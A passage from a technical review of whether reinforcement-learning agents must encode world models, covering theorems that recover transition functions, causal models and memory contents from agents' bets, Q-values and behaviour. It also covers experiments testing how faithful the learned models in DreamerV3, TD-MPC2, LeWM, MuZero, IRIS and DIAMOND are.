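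The theorem also doesn't establish where the model is. Richens and colleagues reason that a network's activations must encode it, since they determine the policy. That is true of the activations across many goals taken together, but while pursuing any one goal the network only has to produce the next action, and the proof doesn't require the activations at that moment to encode the whole transition function.

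Richens and colleagues have a good answer to the objection that the recovery procedure supplies the model and the agent contributes very little. Their procedure is the same for every agent and environment, and it uses only the agent's choices. By contrast, researchers who look for models inside networks often train a second system to read the activations, which can make it unclear how much of the model is in the network and how much is in the second system. The valve regulator shows how the result differs from the good regulator theorem. No procedure could recover the effect of opening the valve from a policy that always shuts it, whereas Richens and colleagues' procedure recovers the effect of every action from the agent's bets.

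### How much the premise assumes

The premise of Theorem 1 is strong, and its goals come close to requiring the agent to state the transition probabilities. An agent that bets well on "at most k of 24" for every k has in effect stated the probability to within a few hundredths. It is less surprising for such an agent to encode the transition function than for an ordinary "general agent" to do so.

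More familiar goals may not require an agent to know the transition probabilities. With no deadline, an agent that moves at random eventually reaches any given state with probability 1, so even perfect success at goals such as "eventually reach the charging station" gives no information about those probabilities. The information comes from goals that also specify what must happen in the step after an action.

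Richens and colleagues reply that the proof uses only a small part of the premise. For each transition, the agent must do well on one bet for each value of k, not on every goal of depth n. They expect many other sets of goals would also work, and Cifuentes's bets with two alternatives support this. In their experiment, recovery still worked when agents failed some goals completely, as long as the average failure rate was low. They also point out that other researchers have built agents that follow new instructions in the same formal language without further training.

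They also conclude that if nobody can learn a domain's dynamics accurately, no agent can have a low failure rate on all deep goals in that domain. In their view, this removes a main reason for preferring model-free methods, which is avoiding the difficulty of learning a model. The reasoning is sound for agents that must handle any goal, and it fits Jin and colleagues' result on reward-free exploration, but it doesn't apply to an agent with a limited range of tasks, such as Herbert.

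### Knowing the agent's goals

The recovery procedure requires the outsider to know which goal the agent is pursuing. Richens and colleagues compare it with planning, which finds a policy from a model and a goal, and with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goal from a model and a policy. Their procedure finds the model from a policy and a goal.

An outsider who knows only an agent's policy can't separate its model from its goal. If the agent runs the machine slowly, it may be acting on a high estimate of the breakdown rate, or its goal may be to save electricity. The procedure therefore doesn't work for someone who only watches an agent pursue unknown goals. The outsider must be able to set many goals for the agent, in a language that it interprets as intended.

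### True dynamics and the agent's beliefs

Theorem 1 concerns the environment's true dynamics, and the failure rate connects the agent's choices to them. Suppose an agent believes that fast runs jam with probability 0.4, when the true figure is 0.2, and bets perfectly according to this belief. It switches bets at k = 10, so the outsider's estimate is 10/24, or 0.42, which is close to the agent's belief but far from the machine's true jam probability. At k = 9, the agent bets on more than nine jams and wins 1.3% of the time, when the other bet would have won 98.7% of the time. Its failure rate is therefore about 0.99, and Theorem 1 guarantees nothing useful.

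Conversely, an agent may have an accurate model but plan badly with it. Its choices then give a poor estimate, but searching its activations might reveal knowledge that its choices don't.

Richens and colleagues offer a variant for recovering the agent's beliefs. It defines δ using the probabilities of success in the agent's own model M instead of the true probabilities. The agent must then choose nearly as well as possible according to M, whether or not it succeeds in reality. The proof is unchanged, and the same procedure recovers M with the same error bound. In the example, the outsider would be right to conclude that the agent's estimate is about 0.4.

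This requirement is weaker than those of older results such as Leonard Savage's representation theorem, which derives beliefs and preferences from choices that obey certain axioms of rationality. Savage's theorem needs strict consistency and the agent's ranking of all available actions, while the variant tolerates some inconsistency and needs only the action the agent takes. But the variant assumes from the start that the agent has a model, so it can't be evidence that agents have them.

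An outsider who sees only the agent's bets can't tell whether 0.42 describes the machine or only the agent's belief about it. Lu and colleagues prove that when an agent performs badly on a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour is nearly optimal. The outsider therefore has to check how often the agent wins.

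## What value functions, changing environments and memory force an agent to encode

The procedures in the previous section use only an agent's choices. A choice shows which of two options the agent prefers but not by how much, so the outsider has to offer many bets to find out. An agent trained by Q-learning also computes a numerical value for each action, and a few of these values can replace many bets.

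### One equation for each reward

Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) prove in *Inverting the Bellman Equation* that an agent with accurate Q-values for enough different reward functions encodes the environment's transition function, even if it never learned an explicit model. With a single reward function, the factory machine's Q-values determined the chance of a breakdown but not the separate chances of a jam and a leak. Each further reward function adds an equation that the transition probabilities must satisfy.

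In their setup, the reward depends on the state the agent arrives in. The Bellman equation for one reward function r is then

Q(s,a) = Σ P(s′|s,a) M(s′), where M(s′) = r(s′) + γV(s′).

Anyone who knows the agent's Q-values, its policy, the rewards and γ can calculate M. Only the transition probabilities are unknown, and the equation is linear in them.

Suppose an agent always runs the machine fast, with γ = 0.8, and has learned Q-values for this policy under three reward functions. The first pays 2.4 whenever the machine is working at the next step, the second pays 6 for a jam, and the third pays 24 for a leak. Under the first, a fast run is worth 9.5, so M is 2.4 + 0.8·9.5 = 10 for a working machine. A broken machine works again after one repair, so its value is also 10, and M for either fault is 0.8·10 = 8. The other two reward functions work the same way, and the equations for a fast run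 are

10p_W + 8p_J + 8p_L = 9.5

4p_W + 9.2p_J + 3.2p_L = 5

4p_W + 3.2p_J + 27.2p_L = 5,

where p_W, p_J and p_L are the probabilities that the machine keeps working, jams or leaks. Subtracting the third equation from the second gives p_J = 4p_L. The first two then become 10p_W + 40p_L = 9.5 and 4p_W + 40p_L = 5, so p_W = 0.75, p_L = 0.05 and p_J = 0.20. These are the true probabilities.

One policy is enough because its Q-values also cover actions it doesn't take, so slow runs have three equations of their own. Adding policies or discount factors can't replace the extra reward functions. If a reward function gives jams and leaks the same reward, the two faults have equal value under every policy and every discount factor. Letcher and colleagues prove that, for any number of states from four up, some environments can't be identified with any single reward function, even from the Q-values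 for all policies and all discount factors.

### How many rewards are enough

The number of reward functions needed depends mainly on how random the environment is.

| Environment | Reward functions that are enough |
|---|---|
| Finite, no randomness | One |
| Finite, each action leads to at most N states | N−1 if the outsider knows which states, otherwise 2N−1 |
| Finite, any randomness | As many as there are states |
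| Continuous, no randomness | A finite number of bell-shaped rewards, or a reward for reaching each small region |
| Continuous, with randomness | Bell-shaped rewards centred on every point of some region, if the agent follows one policy for all of them |

The finite cases hold for almost all reward functions. A robot that can move only to five neighbouring cells would need four or nine rewards, however large its map. The count in the third row is within one of the earlier count of independent functions in value equivalence. Goal-conditioned agents are commonly trained with a reward for reaching each state, and these rewards usually meet the condition in the third row.

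Without randomness, an action's Q-value equals M for the state it leads to, so the outsider looks for the state whose M matches. This fails when two states have the same M. In a maze where only the exit gives a reward, for example, squares equally far from the exit have the same value. Adding random noise to the rewards removes such ties with probability 1. (*Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions* (2025) had already recovered deterministic dynamics from one reward function, but under an assumption that Letcher and colleagues say rarely holds in practice.)

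Breaking a tie with a little noise leaves little room for error in the Q-values. Matching with one reward function is guaranteed to work if every Q-value is within Δ/(2(1+γm)) of its true value, where Δ is the smallest difference in M between any two states and m is the number of actions. With two actions and γ = 0.8, this margin is about 0.19Δ. If the noise separates two states by only 0.01, the guarantee requires Q-values accurate to about 0.002.

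Guaranteeing an accurate model of a random environment also requires very accurate Q-values. Suppose the agent follows one policy and has Q-values for a set of reward functions, one per state, each giving a reward of 1 in its own state and 0 elsewhere. Letcher and colleagues bound the L1 error of the recovered next-state distribution by 4ε/(1−2ε), where ε is the total error in an action's Q-values across all the reward functions. For ε = 0.05, the bound is 0.22, or a total variation distance of 0.11. An action's Q-values add up to 1/(1−γ) across the reward functions, because the agent is in exactly one state at each step. With γ = 0.99 they add up to 100, so a total error of 0.05 is one part in 2,000. These are worst-case bounds, and the researchers' experiments recovered good models from much less accurate Q-values.

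### P-learning

Solving the equations directly is impractical when there are many states, so Letcher and colleagues introduce a method called P-learning. Q-learning adjusts values until they fit the environment, whereas P-learning keeps the agent's values fixed and adjusts a model until it fits them. For a table of states and actions, the update is

P(s,a) ← P(s,a) − αMᵀ(MP(s,a) − Q(s,a)).

Here M is a matrix with one row per reward function and one column per state, P(s,a) is the vector of estimated next-state probabilities, and α is a small step size. The difference MP − Q is the model's error in reproducing the agent's Q-values. P-learning draws all its samples from the model, so it needs no further interaction with the environment.

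Letcher and colleagues prove that this update converges to the best-fitting model closest to the starting guess. If the rewards determine the transition function, the starting guess makes no difference. Otherwise, the starting guess fills in whatever the agent's values don't determine. For example, a version of P-learning that keeps the probabilities valid can be run with only the first of the three reward functions above, starting from equal probabilities. It ends at 0.75 for working and 0.125 for each fault. The 0.75 comes from the agent, but the even split between the faults comes from the starting guess. When the extracted model is a neural network, its initial weights and architecture probably have the same effect, so an accurate extracted model doesn't always prove that the agent had all the information in it.

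The theorem concerns transition accuracy, but it assumes accurate Q-values for every action, and an agent can learn those only by trying the actions. If an agent gave up running the machine fast after one jam, P-learning would recover its false belief that a fast run always breaks the machine. The method also requires access to the Q-values, so it doesn't apply to agents that learn only a policy. The theory doesn't cover agents that see only part of the state.

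### Causal models and changed environments

An accurate transition function describes an environment as it is, but may not be enough once someone changes how the environment works. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent that can act well after a wide enough range of changes must encode a causal model.

A causal model consists of variables, a graph with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, and the probabilities of each variable given its direct causes. The arrows form no loops. An intervention, written do(X = x), sets X to x. The model predicts the result by removing the probabilities for X and keeping those for every other variable.

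Suppose a machine is hot half the time, and it jams 60% of the time when hot and 20% when cool. One explanation is that heat causes jams. Another is that jams cause heat. Under this second explanation, the machine jams 40% of the time, and it is hot 75% of the time when jammed and a third of the time when it isn't jammed. Both explanations give the same probability to every combination of heat and jamming, so you can't distinguish them by watching the machine without intervening. But if someone installs a fan that keeps the machine cool, jams fall to 20% under the first explanation and stay at 40% under the second.

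An agent pursuing new goals in the unchanged environment doesn't need to know which explanation is right. Whether it has to predict jams, heat or both, and whatever the payoffs, the best prediction depends only on the joint probabilities of X and Y, which are the same under both explanations. Adapting to changed environments (domain generalisation) therefore requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed one (task generalisation). Richens and Everitt show that the causal model an agent needs to adapt to all such changes is also enough for any new goal that depends on the same variables, but the reverse doesn't hold. The goal-based theorem of Richens and colleagues recovers the transition function, but not whether the heat in the next state caused the jam.

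### Recovering the direction of cause

The proof resembles the one with bets. Suppose the agent must predict whether the machine will jam, and earns 1 if it is right. The outsider tells it that with probability q the fan is the only change, and with probability 1−q someone also forces a jam. If p is the chance of a jam with the fan alone, the overall chance is 1 − q(1−p). The agent should predict a jam when q is small and switch to predicting no jam when the overall chance falls to one half, at q = 1/(2(1−p)). It switches at q = 0.625 if heat causes jams (p = 0.2) and at q = 0.83 if jams cause heat (p = 0.4), so the outsider can calculate p from the value of q at which the agent switches.

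The outsider then replaces the fan with a heater. If heat causes jams, p rises to 0.6; otherwise it stays at 0.4. In larger models, the outsider starts with the variables that directly affect the agent's payoff and works back to their causes. One variable directly causes another if changing it while holding the rest fixed changes the other's probabilities.

An agent with some regret may switch too early or too late. If its regret is at most 0.1, it can predict wrongly only when the chance of a jam is between 0.45 and 0.55, so the estimate of p in the first case would be between 0.11 and 0.27. Richens and Everitt prove that for small regret, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may go undetected. Conversely, they prove that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can achieve low regret.

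Adapting to a single change may require no causal knowledge. With the fan alone, "no jam" is the better prediction whichever way the causal arrow points. The theorem relies on a very wide range of changes, including interventions on every variable and random mixtures of them, and the agent must respond without retraining. As with the bets, this premise comes close to requiring that the agent have the model. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what has changed. This makes the result stronger, because an agent that had to discover the change would need at least as much knowledge.

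The theorem also implies that if the data doesn't determine which way the arrow points, no training method can guarantee low regret after every such change, unless the agent gets data from changed environments or makes further assumptions. Even with a perfect agent, the recovered model covers only variables that affect the payoff, directly or through what the agent observes. In rare cases it omits some of these too, such as a variable that changes the spread of the payoff but not its average.

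Richens and Everitt assumed that the agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its payoff. That is true of predictions but not of most reinforcement learning, where an action can change those variables, as when running a machine fast heats it up. They expected their result to hold without this assumption, and *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proved it for agents whose actions change the environment. The paper also applies its results to sequential decisions in POMDPs. Under some conditions, one robust agent is enough to recover the full causal model and work out the best policies for other agents in the same environment.

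### What an agent must remember

Agents often aren't told what has changed in their environment. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that knows its goal and sees the current state, but doesn't know which of several environments it is in. It can find out only from what happens as it acts. Its memory can be any function of its history, and its action depends only on its memory and its goal.

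A belief state is enough for good planning here, as in other POMDPs. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) uses a belief state over both states and environments to plan after unknown changes. Yamin and colleagues instead prove what a successful agent's memory must contain, whatever its form.

Their main theorem concerns two environments in which, for some goal, every nearly optimal policy reaches the same state with probability at least ρ. The good actions in that state must be completely different in the two environments, and any other action must lose at least g in value. Let t₁ and t₂ be the steps at which the agent reaches the state in each environment, and ε the most by which its value falls short of the optimum. Then the distributions of its memory in that state differ between the two environments by a total variation distance of at least

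1 − ε/(ργ^t₁·g) − ε/(ργ^t₂·g).

For ρ = 1, γ = 0.99, t₁ = t₂ = 10, g = 0.5 and ε = 0.05, this is 0.78. An agent with a small shortfall must usually take the right action in both environments. Its action probabilities depend only on its memory and goal, so it can behave differently only if its memory differs.

The memory may still contain very little. One bit is enough to distinguish two environments, but nobody could work out the transition probabilities from that bit without already knowing what the environments are like. An agent also doesn't need separate memories for environments that require the same actions.

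Yamin and colleagues recover transition probabilities by adding an assumption about values. They introduce probe goals, whose optimal Q-values are averages of some function of the next state, and assume that the agent's memory is enough to predict these values to within ε_val after any history. A decoder can then calculate the next-state distribution from the memory with an error of at most 2(ε_val + ε_span), where ε_span measures how closely the probes match the functions used to compare distributions. The assumption is similar to Letcher and colleagues' premise, and good performance on ordinary goals doesn't guarantee that it holds.

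### The fork experiment

Yamin and colleagues tested these ideas in a small grid world where a corridor leads to a fork. The agent has to reach the end of one arm. The world has two versions, and in one of them the "up" and "down" controls are swapped. An agent without memory succeeded 19% of the time, while choosing an arm at random would succeed 50% of the time. Agents with memory succeeded 75–88% of the time.

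The researchers then trained a simple classifier to identify which version an agent was in from its network activations. At the first visit to the fork, the classifier did no better than chance for any of the agents. After an agent entered an arm and returned, it was right 97–100% of the time for agents with memory and 50% for the one without. A decoder trained on the activations of one agent with memory had a 17% error rate when predicting the next state at the fork, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common outcome.

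The agents stored what they had learned about the controls, but these results don't quite test the main theorem. The theorem measures an agent's shortfall against the best policy for each environment, which is in effect chosen with the controls already known. The corridor gives no clue about the controls, so an agent's memory can't differ between environments when it first reaches the fork, and no agent can meet the theorem's premise there. In the experiment, memories differed only on later visits, which an agent that knew the controls wouldn't need to make. The theorem is more relevant where an agent can identify its environment before the important choice without losing much reward.

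### How the three results compare

| Result | What the agent does well | What an outsider can recover | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letcher and colleagues | Estimates values under many rewards | The transition function | Which features of a state cause others |
| Richens and Everitt | Acts well after many known changes | A causal model of the variables that affect its payoff | Variables that don't affect the payoff |
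| Yamin and colleagues, main theorem | Acts well without knowing which environment it is in | Differences in memory between environments that need different actions | The transition probabilities |

The factory model that swapped the probabilities of jams and leaks shows how these results differ. Accurate Q-values for a reward of 6 per jam rule the model out, because the true value of always running fast is 5 under that reward, but only 1.25 in the model. An intervention such as adding a guard that prevents all jams can also expose the error, since it would reduce breakdowns to 5% of fast runs on the real machine but only to 20% in the model. An agent that responded well to enough mixtures of such changes would have to know the difference. But the memory theorem doesn't require an agent that might face either the real machine or one with the swapped probabilities to remember which it has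 if jams and leaks cost the same, because it should run both machines fast.

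## Experiments that compare learned models with the true dynamics

When an agent has an explicit model, experimenters can test the model's accuracy more directly than the theorems about capable agents allow. They can run the model on its own, give the same actions to the real environment and check whether the two agree. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested three current systems this way, on control tasks where a simulator provides the true state at every step.

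### Latent rollout consistency

By their definition, a faithful model correctly predicts each code from the previous one and gives every state its own code. This definition doesn't depend on reward, so a faithful model could be used for any task that depends on the state.

Their measure of the first condition is latent rollout consistency (LRC). The encoder turns the start of an episode into a code. The model then receives the recorded actions but no further observations, and predicts each later code from its own previous prediction. For comparison, the encoder also processes what actually happened. After H steps,

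LRC(H) = 1 − Σ(z_H − ẑ_H)² / Σ(z_H − z̄_H)²,

where ẑ_H is the predicted code, z_H is the code of what really happened, and z̄_H is the average of z_H over all test episodes. The sums run over the episodes and over every number in the code. A perfect model scores 100%, a model that always predicts the average scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0.

A high LRC doesn't guarantee faithfulness, because an encoder could achieve one by keeping only the features that are easy to predict. So the researchers also trained small networks, called probes, to predict the true positions and velocities from the codes.

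One experiment tested what each measure detects by deliberately adding errors to a planner that used the true simulator. The task was CartPole, in which the agent moves a cart to swing up and balance a pole hinged to it. With noise only in the transitions, a probe still recovered the state perfectly, while LRC and reward fell together. A probe reads one moment at a time, so it can't detect wrong dynamics. With noise only in the encoder, small errors in the starting code grew during the rollout, so LRC collapsed, although reward could stay high. A low LRC therefore shows that predictions are poor, but not whether the errors come from the encoder or the dynamics.

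### High reward with poor predictions

DreamerV3 learns to reconstruct its observations and predict rewards. TD-MPC2 predicts rewards and values but reconstructs nothing. LeWM, a relative of LeJEPA, learns only to predict its encoding of the next observation, and a separate planner then uses the model. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained all three systems on CartPole, Pendulum (swinging a pole upright) and Reacher (the two-jointed arm). They trained each system on true state vectors and, separately, on images, with four random seeds each. They tested the models on 1,000 episodes of 100 steps per task, using random actions that reached a wide range of states.

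Agents could earn high reward with models that predicted poorly. On CartPole, TD-MPC2 solved the task from images with an LRC of only 30% after ten steps. In all three systems, the CartPole predictions of image-trained models diverged from reality within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds. Over longer horizons, the accuracy of image-trained models approached that of assuming nothing would change.

The researchers suggest that the policy and value networks may compensate for the model's errors. TD-MPC2 also plans only three steps ahead and replans after every step, so its model's predictions for step 30 don't directly affect its actions.

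LeWM has no policy or value network, so its planner depends on the rollouts. Trained on states, it solved CartPole, with an LRC of 99.9% after 30 steps and a reward of 757. Trained on images, it still had an LRC of 97% after ten steps, but earned only 151. Swinging the pole up takes longer than 30 steps, so accuracy over a shorter period doesn't guarantee success. The state-trained LeWM is also an exception to the paper's summary, which states that none of the systems solved its task by modelling the dynamics faithfully. (The researchers built this version themselves, since the original LeWM accepts only images.)

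The random test data may put DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 at a disadvantage, because they learned from their own behaviour and may be accurate only on-policy. LeWM had an advantage because half of its training episodes came from the same kind of random policy as the test data. But the state-trained versions of DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 also learned from their own behaviour, and on CartPole they reached 95% and 97% after ten steps and more than 80% after thirty. Narrow training data therefore can't fully explain the failures with images, though it may reduce accuracy more when a network also has to learn to interpret images.

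### Missing velocities and scrambled states

The probe results suggest that one cause is less accurate encoding of velocities than of positions. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider expressed each probe's error as a percentage of the error of a probe trained on shuffled labels. This percentage was 0–7% for positions in most conditions but 3–22% for velocities, and models trained on images did much worse on velocities than models trained on states. Because a single image doesn't show velocity, the encoder has to infer it from several.

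In a controlled experiment on CartPole, image-trained models received the true velocities whenever the encoder processed an image, but not during the rollout. The table shows LRC after ten steps.

| Input | TD-MPC2 | LeWM |
|---|---|---|
| True state | 97.4% | 100.0% |
| Three images | 29.6% | 96.7% |
| Three images and true velocities | 80.8% | 99.6% |
| One image | 27.7% | 79.4% |
| One image and true velocities | 79.5% | 99.3% |

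Missing velocities thus explain much of TD-MPC2's problem over ten steps, but not over longer periods. After 30 steps, the version with one image and true velocities had an LRC of 5%, compared with 83% for the state-trained version. Yet the two earned almost the same reward, 865 and 878. In LeWM, adding velocities to three images raised the reward only from 151 to 178. Adding velocities didn't improve DreamerV3's predictions, possibly because they reached only the part of the network that processes observations, not the part that predicts.

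The other experiment replaced the images with CartPole's five state variables, scrambled by a function with up to three layers. LeWM's LRC and reward both fell as the number of layers increased, and its planner solved the task only with one layer or none. Missing information can't explain this failure, because the function was invertible and the input therefore always contained the full state, including velocities. The identifiability theorem for LeJEPA also allows an invertible scrambling of the state, but it assumes Gaussian variables, and the angle of a swinging pole isn't Gaussian.

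### MuZero away from its usual behaviour

An earlier study had found a gap between performance and model quality in MuZero. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, examined 80 agents trained on Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and the Atari game Breakout. Since MuZero's training doesn't require its model to predict observations, they tested how accurately it predicted value. For a given sequence of actions, they compared the discounted reward the model predicted with the discounted reward the true environment would give.

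The model's short-range predictions were nearly exact for the agent's own behaviour. The errors grew with the horizon, even within the five or ten steps that training covers. The researchers then tried every possible sequence of four actions, or eight in Cart Pole. The model's error increased as the agent's likelihood of choosing a sequence decreased.

These errors also limited planning. MuZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a tree of possible futures, and a policy network steers the search towards actions like those the agent usually takes. To isolate what the model contributes, He and colleagues removed this guidance and replaced MuZero's value network with simulated play. In Cart Pole, unguided search with the learned model did much worse than the same search with the true dynamics, and in Lunar Lander and Breakout it failed completely.

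They attribute MuZero's success to the guidance, which keeps the search among action sequences that the model predicts well. In Cart Pole, guided search simulated sequences with smaller value errors than unguided search did. They also speculate that the model helps mainly by giving the network a richer representation of values and policies.

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, add that the search averages out some of the model's errors. They trained MuZero together with a decoder that turns its internal states back into pictures of the game. In Go on a small board and in Gomoku (five in a row), the pictures stayed accurate for a few predicted steps but were blurred by step 20. In three Atari games, the pictures of small moving objects such as the ball became inaccurate sooner. But tree search scores a move by the average value of the positions that follow it.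 In Go, averages of 15 or 30 predicted values had much smaller errors than single values, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled. In Gomoku and Pong, the errors stopped growing after a while.

This test compares the predictions with the values that MuZero's own network gives to the real positions, so it measures how far the predictions drift, not whether the values are right. Averaging can't remove an error that always goes in the same direction. When Guei and colleagues allowed thousands of simulations per move, MuZero played better at Go and Gomoku but worse at Breakout and Ms. Pacman, possibly because errors accumulated in the deeper search.

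### Training a new policy in an old model

A model that is accurate mainly around its own agent's behaviour should be poor for training a different policy. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, tested this with five agents that learn Atari games from simulated experience. They froze each agent's final model, trained a new policy from scratch inside it using the agent's own method, and had the new policy play the real game. Pong scores range from −21 to 21.

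| Agent | Agent's own score | Score of the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

The results come from one training run per agent, but the pattern was widespread. The researchers tested four of the agents on 26 games, and the new policy did worse than the agent in 22 to 26 of them, depending on the agent. The frozen Pong models produced consistent pictures under the agents' own policies, but when an outside policy took control, balls vanished or reversed direction for no reason.

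Lu and colleagues suspect that these agents never need a generally reliable model. Each agent keeps refitting its model to new data during training, so the model only has to be accurate near the current policy. To check this, they froze models partway through training while the policies continued to learn. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse and TWISTER showed a weaker effect, but Simulus did not get worse and STORM's results followed no clear pattern. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) also tested a fixed model, in the text-based environment ScienceWorld. As the agent's policy changed, the share of outcomes that the fixed model predicted exactly fell from 81% to 68%, while a model that kept learning stayed at 84–86%.

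When a policy trains only in a frozen model, there is also no real experience to correct it if it exploits an error that raises the predicted reward. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found that errors in Dreamer-type models tend to be optimistic. In four simulated movement tasks, they compared the models' 50-step predictions with what happened when the same actions were carried out in the simulator. The predicted body positions diverged increasingly from the true ones, and the models overestimated the reward. This is probably because rollouts drift towards states that were common in training, and the agent does well in many of those states.

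Engineers often train several predictors and distrust a model where they disagree. This check also failed in these rollouts. Disagreement stayed low or fell while the real error grew, because the predictors agreed about the familiar states. Short rollouts reduce the risk of large errors. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual returns on one task, swinging up a two-link pendulum, and attributes this mainly to a short planning horizon.

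### Probing IRIS and DIAMOND

In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) looked for information inside two models, IRIS and DIAMOND, instead of running them forward. IRIS converts each game image into 16 symbols and predicts the next ones with a transformer, the type of network behind language models. DIAMOND generates the next image by gradually removing noise. Zhang trained linear probes on 10,000 images per game to read the true game state from each network's activations. The true state came from the Atari's memory. The table gives the best R² for Breakout. An R² of 1 is perfect.

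| Variable | Raw pixels | IRIS | DIAMOND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal position | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Ball, vertical position | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Paddle position | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Only the figures for the ball are very useful for judging the models, since a probe can read the paddle and the score equally well from raw pixels. In Pong, which has fewer objects, R² for the ball was 0.97 in IRIS and 0.98 in DIAMOND. But most of the information about the ball comes from interpreting the image. In Breakout, the part of IRIS that produces the symbols had an R² of 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer, which makes the predictions, raised it by only 0.02.

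Zhang also tested whether IRIS uses this information by shifting the activations in one of its layers along the direction that a probe associates with a variable. Larger shifts changed the predictions more, with a correlation of at least 0.96. Zhang takes this as confirmation that the model uses the information, but the evidence is weak because a larger shift in almost any direction would probably change the predictions more. The experiment measured only the size of the change, not whether shifting the activations in the direction associated with the ball being further left moved the predicted ball to the left.

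The results for DIAMOND show that a successful probe implies little about dynamics. Zhang's probe located the Pong ball almost perfectly from DIAMOND's activations, yet the policy that Lu and colleagues trained in a separately trained, frozen copy of the model lost by almost ten points on average. Zhang probed positions in single images, but a player also needs to know how fast the ball is moving and where it will go after a bounce.

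### Whether a more accurate model improves performance

Several recent experiments found that more accurate models help agents, although agents can also do well with poor models. Lu and colleagues trained models of Pong with extra weight on the part of the image that contains the ball. Policies trained in these models scored 6 to 12 points higher in four of the five architectures. The researchers chose the weight using the same scores, which probably exaggerates the gain, and even the best of these policies lost on average.

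*ε-WM* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison by testing eleven models with the same planner on a control task with joint failures. More accurate models tended to get more reward, with a rank correlation of 0.75, and the most accurate one got the most. This is good evidence for that planner, but only on one task. In *Tape* (2026), a benchmark that changes the environment's rules after training, a planner with the true dynamics succeeded 18.7% of the time and an agent modelled on DreamerV3 succeeded 3.6% of the time. The two also choose actions differently, so the difference in models may not explain the whole gap.

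Other experiments found little benefit from more accurate models. *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods* (Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues, 2024) replaced learned models with the true simulator, and the agents hardly learned any faster. Looking more than about five steps ahead usually didn't help either. But these agents used the model only to improve their value estimates. The study left out agents that train on simulated experience as if it were real, because a perfect simulator would obviously help those. Lu and colleagues' new policies also depended on simulated experience in this way, which may be why better models helped them.

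Performance also depends on the planner's value function. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) compared TD-MPC2 with MR.Q, an agent that learns a similar model but normally doesn't plan with it. The two models were about equally accurate. Planning improved TD-MPC2 on 12 of 17 tasks, but adding the same planner to MR.Q made it worse on 16. The researchers traced the harm to MR.Q's value function, which overestimated the results of planning. When they used the lowest of ten value estimates and made a few smaller changes, planning became useful.

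These experiments also show that a planner with a perfect model can still fail if it searches poorly. Suppose only one of ten actions is right at each step and any mistake makes reward impossible. A planner that tries 1,000 random sequences has a 63% chance of finding the right one if it plans three steps ahead, but only a one in ten million chance if it plans ten steps ahead.

Researchers use the term "objective mismatch" when a model is trained to predict accurately but the goal is good control. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) describes prediction accuracy and control performance as often uncorrelated. They can also move in opposite directions during a single training run. In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026), a model of Lunar Lander kept getting more accurate while the reward of a planner that used it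 sometimes rose and then collapsed.

The evidence on language-model agents is also mixed. *Dyna-Think* (2025) found that agents succeeded more often on tasks where they predicted outcomes more accurately, with a correlation of at least 0.32, and that training them to predict outcomes raised both accuracy and success. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026), however, one change to the training made predictions more accurate but task performance worse.

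Such results occur partly because some errors affect the choice of action much more than others. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) reports that correcting the largest part of a model's error can improve its choices less than correcting a smaller part. For example, a model that overestimates the value of every plan by 10 still ranks the best plan first, but a model that overestimates a single plan by 1 may not.

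## Experiments that search for models inside agents trained without one

When an agent has no explicit model, researchers have to recover its predictions from its choices, value estimates or network activations, because it has no component that they can run separately and compare with a simulator.

### Recovering a model from choices

Richens and colleagues tried their betting procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. Each agent learned from a record of 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, and the researchers trained ten agents for each length. Each bet had only two alternatives, as in Cifuentes's method (for the factory machine, r jams in r fast runs or m fast runs without a jam). The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities.

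| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Beyond a depth of about 100, longer bets hardly reduced the error, and only more experience did. Richens and colleagues compared agents with different amounts of experience and found that the error fell roughly as 1/√n, as in their theorem, where n is the greatest depth at which an agent's average failure rate was 4% or less.

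Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. Recovery can still work in such cases because a small error in an agent's beliefs can ruin its performance on a deep goal. Suppose an agent thinks that a fast run jams with probability 0.25, when the true figure is 0.2. If it has to bet on either 100 jams in 100 runs or 600 runs without a jam, it bets on the jams. Both outcomes are extremely unlikely, but the jams are about 500 billion times less likely, so the agent's failure rate is almost exactly 1. An outsider would still infer a probability of 0.25 from its choices, which is only 0.05 too high.

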